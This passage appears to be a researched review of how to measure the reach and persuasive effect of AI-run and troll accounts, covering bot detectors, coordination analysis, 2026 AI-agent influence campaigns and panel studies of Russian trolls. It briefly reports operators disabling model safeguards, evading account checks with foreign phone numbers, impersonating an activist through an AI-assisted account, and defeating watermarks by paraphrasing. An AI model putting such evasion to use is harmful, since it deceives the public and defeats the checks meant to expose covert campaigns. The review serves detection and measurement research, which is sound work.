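Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account worked better. Yang and Menczer compared the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older datasets. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. The best cut-off, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect detector scores 1.

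Human scores varied much more than bot scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the published averages and spreads imply that the cut-off flags about 97% of the bots and about a third of the humans. Those rates would produce an F1 of 0.84, matching the reported figure. The F1 is this high because half the accounts in the test were bots. If bots were 1% of accounts, fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

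Yang and Menczer next applied the cut-off to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets in May 2023, and it flagged 815 (41%). The two researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets in English. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

The laboratory result may be too favourable. The human tweets were written years before ChatGPT, while the bots tweeted in 2023, mostly about cryptocurrencies. Some of the difference in scores could come from the period or the subject, much as the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans in an older dataset.

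Human judges are also hard to evaluate. Yang and Menczer write that even experts cannot easily tell that the fox8 accounts are AI-run by inspecting them one at a time. The same difficulty limits their own check of the 250 accounts. Most of the flags must have been wrong, because it is very unlikely that 41% of Twitter's users were AI-run in May 2023, but their check cannot establish the exact error rate.

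These tests covered one botnet and one company's model. Both language models and detectors have changed since, so the error rates do not apply to accounts in 2026. Measuring them again requires a set of accounts known to be AI-run, and accounts that reveal that they are AI-run are the least suitable.

### Finding accounts that act together

The fox8 accounts were easier to recognise as a group than individually. Each account had, on average, about 14 followers from within the group, with little variation, whereas follower counts vary widely in ordinary networks. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%. Among the other accounts that had posted the ChatGPT phrase, it was 0.016%, about a twelfth as high.

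Coordination detectors measure how similarly each pair of accounts behaves, for example by counting the links that both have shared. They then connect the pairs whose similarity is above a cut-off and look for clusters. Because the detectors ignore the wording of posts, rewriting the posts does not affect the result.

Chance alone can produce many matches between unconnected accounts. Suppose 10,000 unconnected people each share 10 links chosen at random from a pool of 1,000. Any two of them have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sharing three or more of the same links, but 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs, so roughly 4,000 pairs would pass a cut-off of three. Real people would produce many more, because some links are far more popular than others and friends read the same news. A useful cut-off therefore depends on how many links people in that discussion normally have in common. Yang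 and Menczer note that these methods can be precise in specific cases but tend to work poorly when applied to others.

Coordination can also be hard to define. The Jerusalem Post reported that agents run by IntelEye, the Tel Aviv company that bought 10,000 accounts, posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. A detector that grouped accounts by message might have split them into two opposing camps. A platform could still have connected them if they shared devices or internet addresses.

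AI companies can sometimes link published text to the prompts that produced it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites. In September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators trace them to one Claude account. Outsiders could have noticed the articles, but only Anthropic could see the prompts used to write them.

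### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

In The New York Times of 18 September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported, in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to run accounts. Agents are models connected to software that lets them complete tasks on their own. Unnamed American officials and security researchers said that hundreds of agents had opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The officials considered the campaigns crude and said that operators had turned off the models' safeguards in most cases.

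A longer reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reports that the Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers in total but gives no figures for the Chinese campaign. It attributes the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and the two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

The Iranian campaign is probably the network that Meta announced in August. In both, accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted anti-Republican memes and tagged journalists, and the follower counts nearly match. But the officials described AI agents that handled every stage of a campaign, while Meta told Axios that operators used AI for some of the content, such as memes. The network would count as AI-run under the officials' description but possibly not under Meta's.

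The table covers the main campaigns for which figures are available.

| Campaign | Accounts | Output or audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | 4 on Facebook, 31 on Instagram | About 79,400 followers and "meaningful but limited" engagement | Axios |
| IntelEye, on the Israeli election | About 1,000 working, according to the company; thousands, according to a US official | Political comments; no view count | The Jerusalem Post; *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* |
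| Israeli influence-for-hire network | 215 on Facebook, 1,044 on Instagram | About 248,000 Instagram followers | Meta |
| French advertising agency | About 320 on X | At least 8,913 articles, mostly with little visible engagement | Anthropic |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 on X | Millions of views in the operator's own records | Anthropic |
| Influence network linked to the United Arab Emirates | About 300 on several platforms | No confirmed effect on policy or broad public attention | Anthropic |

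None of these sources reports a measured change in anyone's beliefs. Some of the audience figures are also unreliable. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many artificial views to give a politician, and one request was for a million. Its view counts may therefore include very few people.

Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. It placed the French and Malaysian operations in category two. Its highest rating among the nine cases was category four, for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast through a local radio station. In that case and several others, people used Claude to write material for established media, so the size of the audience is little evidence of what automated accounts can do.

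The scale measures how far content spreads, so it can give a low rating to an unusually persuasive campaign. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group linked to the Iranian opposition organisation MEK copied a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn the style, then held political conversations with contacts who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic put this operation in category two. A message from a trusted friend might change more minds than a stranger's post that 10,000 people scroll past, but nobody measured what the contacts believed before or afterwards.

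DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, although generative AI can increase their quantity and quality. The reports can show that campaigns exist and roughly what they produced. Almost the only evidence they offer about effects on belief is low engagement, which makes a large effect less likely for most of these campaigns but does not rule one out.

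### The campaigns that nobody caught

All these campaigns became public because somebody detected them, and undetected campaigns may be different. Suppose there are 80 crude campaigns that each convince 100 people and 20 careful ones that each convince 2,000. If platforms catch half of the crude campaigns and one in 20 of the careful ones, researchers will know about 40 crude campaigns and one careful one. The known campaigns convince an average of 146 people each, while the average for all 100 is 480.

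Published cases could also overstate the average campaign's reach, even if they miss the most successful campaigns. A campaign with a large audience attracts complaints and journalists, while one that nobody reads may run unnoticed for years. Companies then choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel rather than typical.

Detection methods also find some operators more easily than others. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta found an Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages partly through its links to Iranian operations Meta already knew about. A new group would not have had such links. Commercial AI companies can find only groups that use their models. The 2026 agents ran on open models, which anyone can download. When an operator runs one on private hardware, no company has the logs.

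Taking a campaign down also changes the outcome researchers want to measure. Anthropic removed the French operation before it could build an audience. The operation's low engagement partly reflects this early removal, so it is a poor estimate of what a similar operation would achieve if nobody stopped it.

Meta told Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca, that it had found over 99% of the fake accounts it disabled before any user reported them. That percentage covers only accounts Meta disabled, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts Meta missed. In a report on its European services, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. This estimate is more useful because it attempts to include accounts still in use, but it covers fakes of every kind and could miss AI-run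 accounts that pass for human.

Ecologists' method for estimating how many animals they missed might also work for influence campaigns. If two independent searches find 30 and 20 campaigns, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10, or 60. The method requires independent searches, but AI companies and platforms pass each other tips. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) reports that Meta removed the accounts of a campaign promoting "IBI", apparently the fictitious International Burke Institute, after receiving information from OpenAI. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation through another OpenAI tip.

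Tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too small. If six of the 10 shared campaigns in the example came from tips, the first search would have found only 24 campaigns without those tips, and only four would have been shared. The estimate would then be 24 × 20 / 4, or 120. Companies could improve the estimates by recording how they first found each campaign, but they might all still miss some careful campaigns.

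### Proof of personhood and labels

Researchers could measure a detector's errors if they knew for certain who ran some of the accounts. Proof of personhood is one possible way to find out. An issuer checks that somebody is a real person who has not already enrolled, for example by inspecting identity documents, and gives them a digital credential. A platform can then check the credential, ideally without learning the person's name.

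A credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person writes the posts. A paid troll would pass, as would somebody who lets a language model run the account or sells the credential. Accounts are already traded, and IntelEye used that market. Anthropic also found Iranian operators using foreign phone numbers to get past its checks. Stricter checks would make evasion more expensive, but would also exclude more people who lack documents or have good reasons not to show them. The MEK-linked operation compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories, and an issuer's records could be put to similar use if they leaked.

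When credentials are voluntary, researchers cannot use the lack of one as a label for bots, because many people may not have one either. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and 60% of the 9,500 humans get a credential but none of the bots do. That leaves 3,800 humans and 500 bots without one, so 88% of the accounts without a credential belong to people.

The verified humans would be more useful, since researchers could count how many of them a detector wrongly flags. But they may behave differently from other people. Suppose 60% of humans are verified, and the detector flags 3% of them and 8% of the rest. Its false positive rate across all humans is then 5%, but a researcher who tested it only on verified humans would use 3%. If the detector catches 90% of bots and 5% of accounts are bots, the researcher would estimate that 7.2% are.

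Labels for AI-run accounts would help researchers measure how many bots a detector misses. A platform could require operators to declare such accounts, but the operators of covert campaigns would have little reason to comply. Researchers would then be testing detectors on bots whose operators had declared them, as they did with Botometer. Yang and Menczer mention a stricter proposal under which platforms could ask an account's operator to prove that a post came from a person before showing it to a large audience. This would limit the checks to posts shown to many people, but a person could still submit text that a model wrote.

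AI companies could instead watermark the text their models write, for example by making a model use certain words slightly more often than usual. Yang and Menczer cite studies in which paraphrasing made watermarks much harder to detect, and note that users of open models can remove them. A watermark can therefore help confirm that a company's model wrote a text, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that a person did.

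Labels that users can see could also change the effect researchers are trying to measure. Yang and Menczer cite research suggesting that warning people about bots may reinforce their existing biases. People who see labels on a few accounts might trust the unlabelled ones more, or start dismissing opponents as bots. For measurement, it would be better to show the labels only to researchers.

The logs of AI companies could provide labels of this kind. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched text from Claude word for word, which is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. Companies and platforms could compare their records, perhaps through the AI Influence Observatory that Schroeder and colleagues proposed, and build a set of posts whose source they knew. To avoid repeating the selection problem, they would have to sample at random from all the model's output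 that reached the platform, including output that no investigator had flagged. That would require access to the private text of many ordinary users, and would still miss posts from models that operators run themselves.

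## Studies that compare people's survey answers before and after exposure

When a platform names the accounts in a past campaign, researchers can identify them without a detector. If some people were answering surveys while the campaign ran, researchers can check whether those who encountered the accounts changed their opinions more than those who did not. Two teams have done this for the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St. Petersburg with close links to the Russian government that ran false accounts on Twitter before and after the 2016 American election. Neither team found an effect, but both studies included few people who encountered the accounts often, which limits what they can rule out.

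### How the design works

Researchers ask a group of people the same questions at least twice, which makes the group a panel. The participants also share their Twitter names, so the researchers can see whom they follow and count their contact with accounts on the platform's list. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

$$Y_{i,2}-Y_{i,1}=\alpha+\beta E_i+\varepsilon_i$$

$Y_{i,1}$ and $Y_{i,2}$ are person $i$'s earlier and later answers, and $E_i$ is her exposure to the accounts. The average change among people with no exposure is $\alpha$, the extra change that goes with exposure is $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else.

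Subtracting the earlier answer removes stable differences between people. A committed Republican starts out closer to Donald Trump than a Democrat does, but that gap is in both answers, so it cancels out. The estimate is still biased if exposed people would have changed at a different rate without the exposure. Suppose support for a border wall rises by 5 points among people who watch a lot of cable news and by 1 point among everyone else, and only the cable viewers see posts from Russian accounts. The estimate of $\beta$ would be 4 points even if those posts had no effect.

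### Twitter's list of Russian accounts

Most of the IRA's accounts were troll accounts, not bots. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described operatives "masquerading as Americans". Joshua Tucker, an author of the larger of the two studies, made the same distinction to Hendrix in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (2023). Some of the posting was automatic. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (Serafino, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that IRA accounts often shared news links through an automation service called Twitterfeed, but journalists and public figures used similar tools. The Columbia Journalism Review still referred to "Russian bot activity" when it covered Tucker's study.

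Twitter (2018) counted 50,258 Russian-linked automated accounts that had tweeted about the election, 13 times the number of accounts then on its IRA list. Neither panel study covers these automated accounts, so the best-known evidence that "Russian bots" changed nobody's mind is mostly about accounts run by people.

Using Twitter's list avoids a bot detector's errors but introduces any errors Twitter made. In 2019 Twitter said it published accounts only when it could find "clear, verifiable associations" with a state. That rule should give high precision, but nobody outside the company knows the sensitivity. Twitter has not published the details of how it identified the accounts.

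Twitter also kept changing the list. It added 1,062 accounts in January 2018, bringing the total to 3,841, and later decided that 228 of those belonged to a network in Venezuela. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that removing the 228 invalidated central parts of a Bloomberg article about what the Russian trolls had done in 2017.

Other researchers have looked for accounts that Twitter missed. Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019), in *Still Out There*, trained models to tell known Russian trolls from 170,000 other accounts. Serafino and colleagues found a group of suspended accounts that shared similar material to the IRA's accounts and outnumbered them 60 to 1. Twitter considered searches for similar accounts deeply flawed because trolls imitate real people, so the searches will find real people too. Twitter also suspends accounts for ordinary spam, so the group Serafino and colleagues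 found may include few or no Russian accounts.

If the list missed many accounts, some people counted as unexposed had actually encountered the campaign. This would tend to make both studies understate the campaign's effect, as with bots that a detector misses.

### Partisan Twitter users in late 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov had surveyed them in October and November 2017 for a different project, an experiment in which some of them were paid to follow a bot.

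Twitter gave the researchers the identities of 4,256 IRA accounts. People counted as exposed if they liked or retweeted a troll's tweet, liked a tweet that mentioned a troll, followed a troll, or followed somebody who mentioned one. By this definition, 19% of the panel had been exposed at some point, but mostly outside the month between the two surveys. To compare people before and after their first exposure, the researchers excluded anyone exposed before October, which left 44 newly exposed people and 1,106 others.

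They examined six outcomes. Four came from the surveys: how warmly people rated the other party from 0 to 100, how unhappy they would be to have its members as relatives or colleagues, where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative, and how they answered ten questions on political issues. The other two, taken from Twitter, were the number of political accounts a person followed and the share of those accounts on the person's own side.

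Bail and colleagues estimated the effects with a Bayesian causal forest, which adds together many small decision trees. The trees predict how much each person would have changed without meeting a troll, given their age, income, party, interest in news and other characteristics. The method also accounts for how likely each person was to meet a troll. The estimated effect was not distinguishable from zero for any of the six outcomes.

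With only 44 exposed people, that leaves room for fairly large effects. In a simple comparison of two averages, measured in standard deviations (SDs) of the outcome, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{44}+\frac{1}{1106}}\approx 0.15$$

and the margin of error about 0.30 SD either way. If people's ratings of the other party typically changed with an SD of 20 points between surveys, an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true effect of 6 points in either direction. A larger comparison group would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 44. The causal forest may have narrowed the margin somewhat by using people's other characteristics.

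Because 44 people was a small sample, Bail and colleagues also ran a check over a longer period. YouGov had asked nearly all the same people to place themselves on a five-point ideology scale at various times between February 2016 and April 2018, so more of them had encountered a troll between two surveys. The researchers again found no significant effect. The margins in the table are for simple comparisons like the one above.

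| Comparison | Exposed | Others | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes over one month | 44 | 1,106 | ±0.30 SD |
| Ideology only, at least one contact | 213 | 1,017 | ±0.15 SD |
| Ideology only, at least two contacts | 110 | 1,120 | ±0.20 SD |
| Ideology only, at least three contacts | 67 | 1,163 | ±0.25 SD |

The longer check is more precise, but it measures a less interesting outcome. Someone could come to despise the other party without moving from "liberal" to "very liberal", and Bail and colleagues suggest that ideology may be harder to shift than the other attitudes they measured.

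The main study's timing is a bigger problem. Twitter had suspended many of the trolls in early 2017, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. The 44 had no recorded contact with the trolls until after the suspensions, so they are an odd group to use for judging the campaign's effects at its height. The results did not change when the team included people who had been exposed earlier.

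Twitter had also deleted retweets of the trolls' posts, so the team could not tell when somebody had seen a troll's post through a friend's retweet. Bail and colleagues argued that this mattered little, since people engaged with trolls through retweets much less often than through mentions. But retweets turned out to be the main way trolls' posts reached people in 2016, and some of the 1,106 people in the study had probably seen posts that it could not count.

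### Who received the Russian posts in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, had better timing, partly by luck. They started a YouGov panel in April 2016 without knowing that the trolls existed. The 1,496 respondents answered again just before the election and reported afterwards how they had voted. During the campaign, the researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts, including retweets, from all the accounts the respondents followed. When Twitter released its list of troll accounts, they could search this collection for the trolls' posts.

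At least one Russian post had appeared in the timelines of 63% of respondents, which would be 32 million people if the same share applied to the estimated 51 million American adults on Twitter. But most of those exposed saw few of the posts, since 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% accounted for 98%.

Respondents' timelines contained 786,634 posts from foreign influence campaigns, 86% of them Russian. The most exposed 1% of respondents, about 15 people, would therefore have had roughly 140 Russian posts each per day. The least exposed 90% would have averaged about 10 each over eight months.

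Over the final month, the average respondent had about 4 Russian posts a day in her timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero, so even the average of 4 doesn't describe a typical person. Exposure to news media and politicians was also concentrated, but much less so. The top 1% accounted for 24% of exposures to news media and 37% of those to politicians.

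In Eady and colleagues' data, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content. *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?* (2018) found that retweets were similarly concentrated in a separate collection of tweets, where three trolls received over 89% of all the retweets that Russian trolls got. The most successful, TEN_GOP, posed as the Republican Party of Tennessee.

Most people received these posts because someone they followed had retweeted them. By election day, retweets made up 75–80% of exposures. The study therefore mainly measures the effect of reading short posts shared by someone the reader follows. The data contain little evidence about the effect of a troll or an AI-run account that argues with one person for an hour.

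Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues looked for similarly high exposure among strong Democrats, whom the IRA might have wanted to discourage from supporting Hillary Clinton, but did not find it.

### Testing whether an effect is negligible

The researchers then compared respondents' answers in April and October on eight issues, such as a ban on Muslims travelling to the United States, and on ideology. For each of these nine subjects, they also measured how far apart people thought Trump and Clinton were, giving 18 outcomes in total. They analysed each outcome twice, once using only whether a person had received any Russian posts and once using the logarithm of one plus the number of posts.

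The logarithm keeps the 15 heaviest recipients from determining the whole result, but it also builds in the assumption that each additional post has less effect than the one before. On this scale, going from no posts to 10 counts for almost a quarter as much as going from none to 30,000. If a few posts do nothing and persuasion only starts after hundreds, the model will fit badly.

Two of the 36 results were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance, and neither suggested that exposure made the candidates seem further apart. But a result can be non-significant because the study is small as easily as because the effect is small, so Eady and colleagues used equivalence testing. In a normal test, researchers assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that. In an equivalence test, they instead assume that the effect is at least as large as some bound, $\Delta$,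 and look for evidence that it is smaller.

Because effects can go in either direction, this takes two one-sided tests. With an estimate $\hat\beta$ and a standard error $SE$, researchers conclude that the effect is between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ if

$$\frac{\hat\beta+\Delta}{SE}>1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\hat\beta-\Delta}{SE}<-1.645$$

This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds. Suppose the estimate is 0.05 SD and the bounds are ±0.2 SD. With a standard error of 0.06, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so researchers can reject effects of 0.2 SD or more. With a standard error of 0.10, it runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so they cannot reject them. The estimate is not statistically significant in either case, but only with the smaller standard error is it evidence that the effect is small.

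Eady and colleagues could reject relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for 17 of the 18 outcomes. The estimates were around 0.05 SD.

Whether an effect below 0.2 SD is negligible is debatable. If opinions on a border wall follow a bell curve and half the public supports it, a shift of 0.2 SD would raise support to 58%, a large gain for a political campaign. The study measured the change in each person's answers, which probably varies less than the answers themselves. If it varies half as much, the same bound would allow a rise only to 54%. Eady and colleagues mention a large field experiment in which targeted issue ads moved opinion by about 0.01 SD, a twentieth of their bound. Their results rule out that the trolls were far more persuasive than professional advertisers, but not that they were equally persuasive or several times more so.

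### The estimate for votes

To measure vote switching, the researchers scored each respondent +1 if she preferred Clinton in April and voted for Trump, −1 if she did the reverse, and 0 if she did not switch. They used their model to predict everyone's score with their actual exposure and with no exposure, then averaged the differences. Exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in voting for Trump (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). Their two other measures, one based on how people ranked the candidates and one that also counted third-party votes and staying at home, both gave −0.4.

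Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest. His margins were smaller in Michigan (about 0.2 points) and Pennsylvania (about 0.7). But Clinton needed all three states to win, so if the trolls had the same effect everywhere, Wisconsin's is still the right margin to use.

The paper states that the predicted gain for Trump was below 0.7 points in 95% of simulations. That figure should be 0.78, the upper end of the 90% interval, because a 90% interval leaves 5% of simulations above its upper end. The difference is small, but the Wisconsin margin falls between the two figures, just below 0.78.

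A more important problem is that the two numbers are in different units. The study counts people who switched from Clinton to Trump, and each switch changes the margin by two votes because Clinton loses one and Trump gains one. A net switch by about 0.39% of voters would have been enough to account for Trump's lead in Wisconsin, and an effect of that size is well within the interval.

But all the respondents used Twitter, and only about 21% of American adults did. If Twitter users vote at the same rate as everyone else and the trolls affected only them, about 1.8% of them would have had to switch to move 0.39% of all voters, which is more than twice the upper end of the interval. So the estimate is stronger evidence against a decisive direct effect than the paper's own comparison suggests, provided that confounding has not distorted it and that Wisconsin's Twitter users resembled the national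 panel.

The interval is consistent with a wide range of smaller effects. If every adult on Twitter had voted, its upper end would represent almost 400,000 net switches to Trump nationwide, and its lower end almost 590,000 to Clinton. The paper reports "no evidence of a meaningful relationship", which is fair. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote in its online summary of the study by Eady and colleagues that the accounts "didn't change attitudes or voting behavior", but the interval cannot establish that.

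### Objections and replies

Tucker told Hendrix that the study tests an "observable implication" of persuasion. If the trolls changed minds, people who received more of their posts should have changed their views more. The test is reasonable, but confounding can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

In the scoring of votes, somebody who preferred Trump in April can only score 0 or −1, because she cannot move further towards him. Suppose 5% of people on each side switch for reasons unrelated to Russia, and that 80% of the exposed group and 40% of the unexposed group start out preferring Trump. The exposed group's average score will be −3 points and the unexposed group's +1, so trolls with no effect would appear to have moved votes 4 points away from Trump. A real effect of 4 points in his favour would look like zero. Eady and colleagues also ran a model that adjusts for whom people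 preferred in April, which deals with this particular problem, and got much the same results.

Other sources of confounding remain. The researchers point out that most people received Russian posts incidentally, through retweets, but concede that people still choose to follow the kind of account that retweets such posts. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises the same objection to Bail and colleagues' estimates, and cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often and in what tone they tweeted after IRA accounts contacted them. That finding is also only a correlation, and tone is a poor measure of belief, so it is a weak reason to reject the panel results.

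Another objection is that the study counts posts people could have seen, because Twitter never released data on what they did see. Tucker replied, correctly, that this count is an upper limit on exposure, but it does not give an upper limit on the effect. If only a third of the people with a Russian post in their timeline noticed one, comparing people with and without such posts would show about a third of the effect of reading one. Tucker's better reply is that exposure was so concentrated that the measure must have separated people who saw many posts from people who saw almost none. This is true for the 15 people with 140 posts a day, but 15 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

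Both teams think the trolls failed partly because they reached people who already agreed with them. This is a good explanation for 2016, and it makes a large effect on the election less likely. It also means the studies contain little information about how the posts would affect people who didn't already agree. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the result could have been different if the posts had reached different people. A future campaign that reached undecided voters could have a larger effect even if its messages were no better.

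CJR quoted Jack Holmes, a writer at Esquire, who compared studying Twitter instead of Facebook to "studying a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River". Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian content over two years. Eady and colleagues reply that Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter, so the campaign reached a similar share of each. Tucker agreed that the study could not settle what had happened on Facebook, or what effect Russia's hacking and leaking of emails had. Facebook could also have affected the Twitter results, because people in the comparison group, who saw no Russian posts on Twitter, may have seen them on Facebook.

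News coverage poses a harder problem for the design. American news organisations quoted IRA tweets as the views of ordinary citizens, and a troll's tweet on the evening news could reach millions of people who had never followed anyone who retweeted it. If this coverage shifted the answers of exposed and unexposed respondents equally, it would raise $\alpha$ and leave $\beta$ unchanged, however large the effect. Tucker replied that one such story would have competed with all the other news of a long campaign. He is probably right about any single story, but there is no way to test this with his data.

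Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of the Russian Twitter campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so to weaken their trust in elections. Tucker called this speculation. This effect is easier to study than that of the original tweets, because researchers can show news stories about the campaign to randomly chosen people. *Supplementary information files for Russian meddling in U.S. elections* describes an experiment of this kind with 916 American social media users.

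### Panel studies since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a direct reanalysis of either study, although both teams released data. Newer panel studies mostly address other questions. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) reports on two panels, one followed through the 2020 election and the other through seven months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, the researchers picked true and false claims from stories popular on social media, then asked participants to judge them. Software recorded Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram use on the phones and computers of 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the pandemic panel.

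People who spent more time on any of the four platforms did not become significantly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Tracking people's social media use is better than asking them about it. Those who reported using YouTube more did slightly better on the claims, but the recorded data showed no such pattern. However, time on a platform is a very indirect measure of contact with bots. If bots misled the 1% of users who met them constantly, the average across all users would barely change. Li and colleagues note that a small number of people consume much of the false information online, and that the results might differ for them.

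Linking surveys to accounts is also difficult. *A multilevel network approach to revealing patterns of online political selective exposure* reports a survey of 1,018 people during Brazil's 2022 election. Of these, 403 agreed to share a Twitter name, but only 271 of the names belonged to real accounts. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, published in November 2026, has a larger linked panel of 2,567 people, but its data end in January 2021, before language models could run convincing accounts.

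A study like Eady and colleagues' needs a panel that is already running before anyone knows about the campaign, and the researchers have to save posts from the panel members' contacts before the platform deletes them. The panel also has to be large enough to include the few people who receive most of the campaign's posts. If exposure were as concentrated as it was in 2016, the Brazilian panel of 271 would include about three of these people.

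## Studies of posts, networks and sudden changes in bot activity

Researchers who are willing to judge influence from public posts can do without a survey panel. Until 2023 they could download millions of tweets, with exact times and records of who had retweeted whom, and check whether people posted more, or differently, after bots had posted. The hard part is separating the bots' influence from everything else that makes people post.

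### Bots and human tweets in 2016

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, analysed about 2.7 million tweets on the Brexit referendum and 7.2 million on the 2016 American election, all of which clearly favoured one side. They marked an account as suspicious on any day when it met at least one of four conditions:

- it posted an unusually large number of tweets, with a threshold of 10
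- it posted at least five tweets between midnight and 6 a.m.
- it posted the same text three or more times
- it had opened shortly before the vote and tweeted far more than normal for its age

An account counted as a bot if it was suspicious on more than half of its days in the data. By this rule, bots were 0.24% of the accounts in the Brexit data but wrote 12.4% of the tweets. In the American data, they were 0.2% of the accounts and wrote 8% of the tweets.

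The rule would misclassify some people. Midnight in London is early evening in New York, so an American who tweeted about Brexit after dinner could look like a bot. The rule could also flag someone in Britain who stayed up for the referendum result, tweeted five times and never mentioned Brexit again. The regression results were similar under stricter rules, including one that required accounts to meet all four conditions and be active on at least three days.

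The researchers also compared their labels with Botometer's, and the two agreed on 90% of accounts. This gives the labels only limited support, because the rule labels almost everyone human. If the rule flagged as small a share of the accounts in this comparison, Botometer must have flagged about 10% of them, roughly 40 times as many as the rule did. Better evidence is that half of the supposed bots had later disappeared from Twitter, compared with about 20% of the supposed humans.

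Gorodnichenko and colleagues first took tweets with more than five retweets and counted how often people and bots retweeted each one in every ten-minute period for two hours. In the first ten minutes, ten original Brexit tweets by humans got about 40 retweets from humans and two from bots. Humans retweeted bots' tweets only slightly less than other humans' tweets. But the average Brexit tweet got only 0.5 retweets, so the comparison leaves out most tweets that failed to spread. If one in ten human tweets but only one in 100 bot tweets passed five retweets, the tweets that did could still look equally successful.

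They then used a time-series model to include new tweets as well as retweets. In simplified form, it is:

$$\ln H_{t+h}=\alpha_h \ln B_t+\beta_h \ln B'_t+\text{controls}+\text{error}$$

$H_{t+h}$ is the number of tweets by humans on one side, $h$ ten-minute periods after time $t$. $B_t$ and $B'_t$ are the numbers of tweets by bots on the same side and the opposite side. If $\alpha_h$ is 0.1, a 1% increase in tweets by bots on the same side is associated with a 0.1% increase in human tweets. Humans wrote about seven Brexit tweets for every one by a bot, so that would be about 0.7 extra human tweets per extra bot tweet. The controls cover everyone's activity over the previous four hours, the day of the campaign, and the usual pattern for each hour of the week.

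Human tweeting rose after bots tweeted, especially when the bots supported the same side as the humans. Tweets tended to be followed by others with the same sentiment, whether positive or negative. Gorodnichenko and colleagues describe this as suggestive and state that observational data from the two votes does "not allow us to establish causal effects". When they call bots causal for human tweeting, they mean Granger causality, in which one series helps to predict another.

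One time series can predict another without affecting it. Suppose a newspaper publishes a surprising poll at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. Bots programmed to share headlines post it by 2:01, and people who read the newspaper start tweeting about it at 2:10. The bots' tweets predict the human ones, even if none of those people saw a bot's tweet. Controlling for the usual Tuesday afternoon pattern does not remove the effect of that day's news.

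The model also assumes that bots never respond to humans within the same ten minutes, but the retweet counts show that a few do. If a bot joined a lively conversation within seconds, the model would attribute the rest of it to the bot. The researchers' best defence is that human tweets about Brexit fell sharply during England's and Wales's matches at the 2016 European football championship, while bots tweeted as usual. This makes it unlikely that most bots were copying people's overall activity, but bots and people could still both have been reacting to political news.

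A working-paper version from 2018 used the correlation between tweets and votes to convert the additional tweets into votes. It suggested that bots might have added 1.76 percentage points to the Leave vote and 3.23 points to Trump's, and newspapers reported these figures widely. But the correlation exists largely because people tweet in favour of the side they already support, so there is little reason to think that bots' tweets would add votes at the same rate.

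### Why similar people look influenced

People tend to follow accounts they agree with, a pattern called homophily. As a result, friends resemble each other even when neither has influenced the other, and so do bots and their followers.

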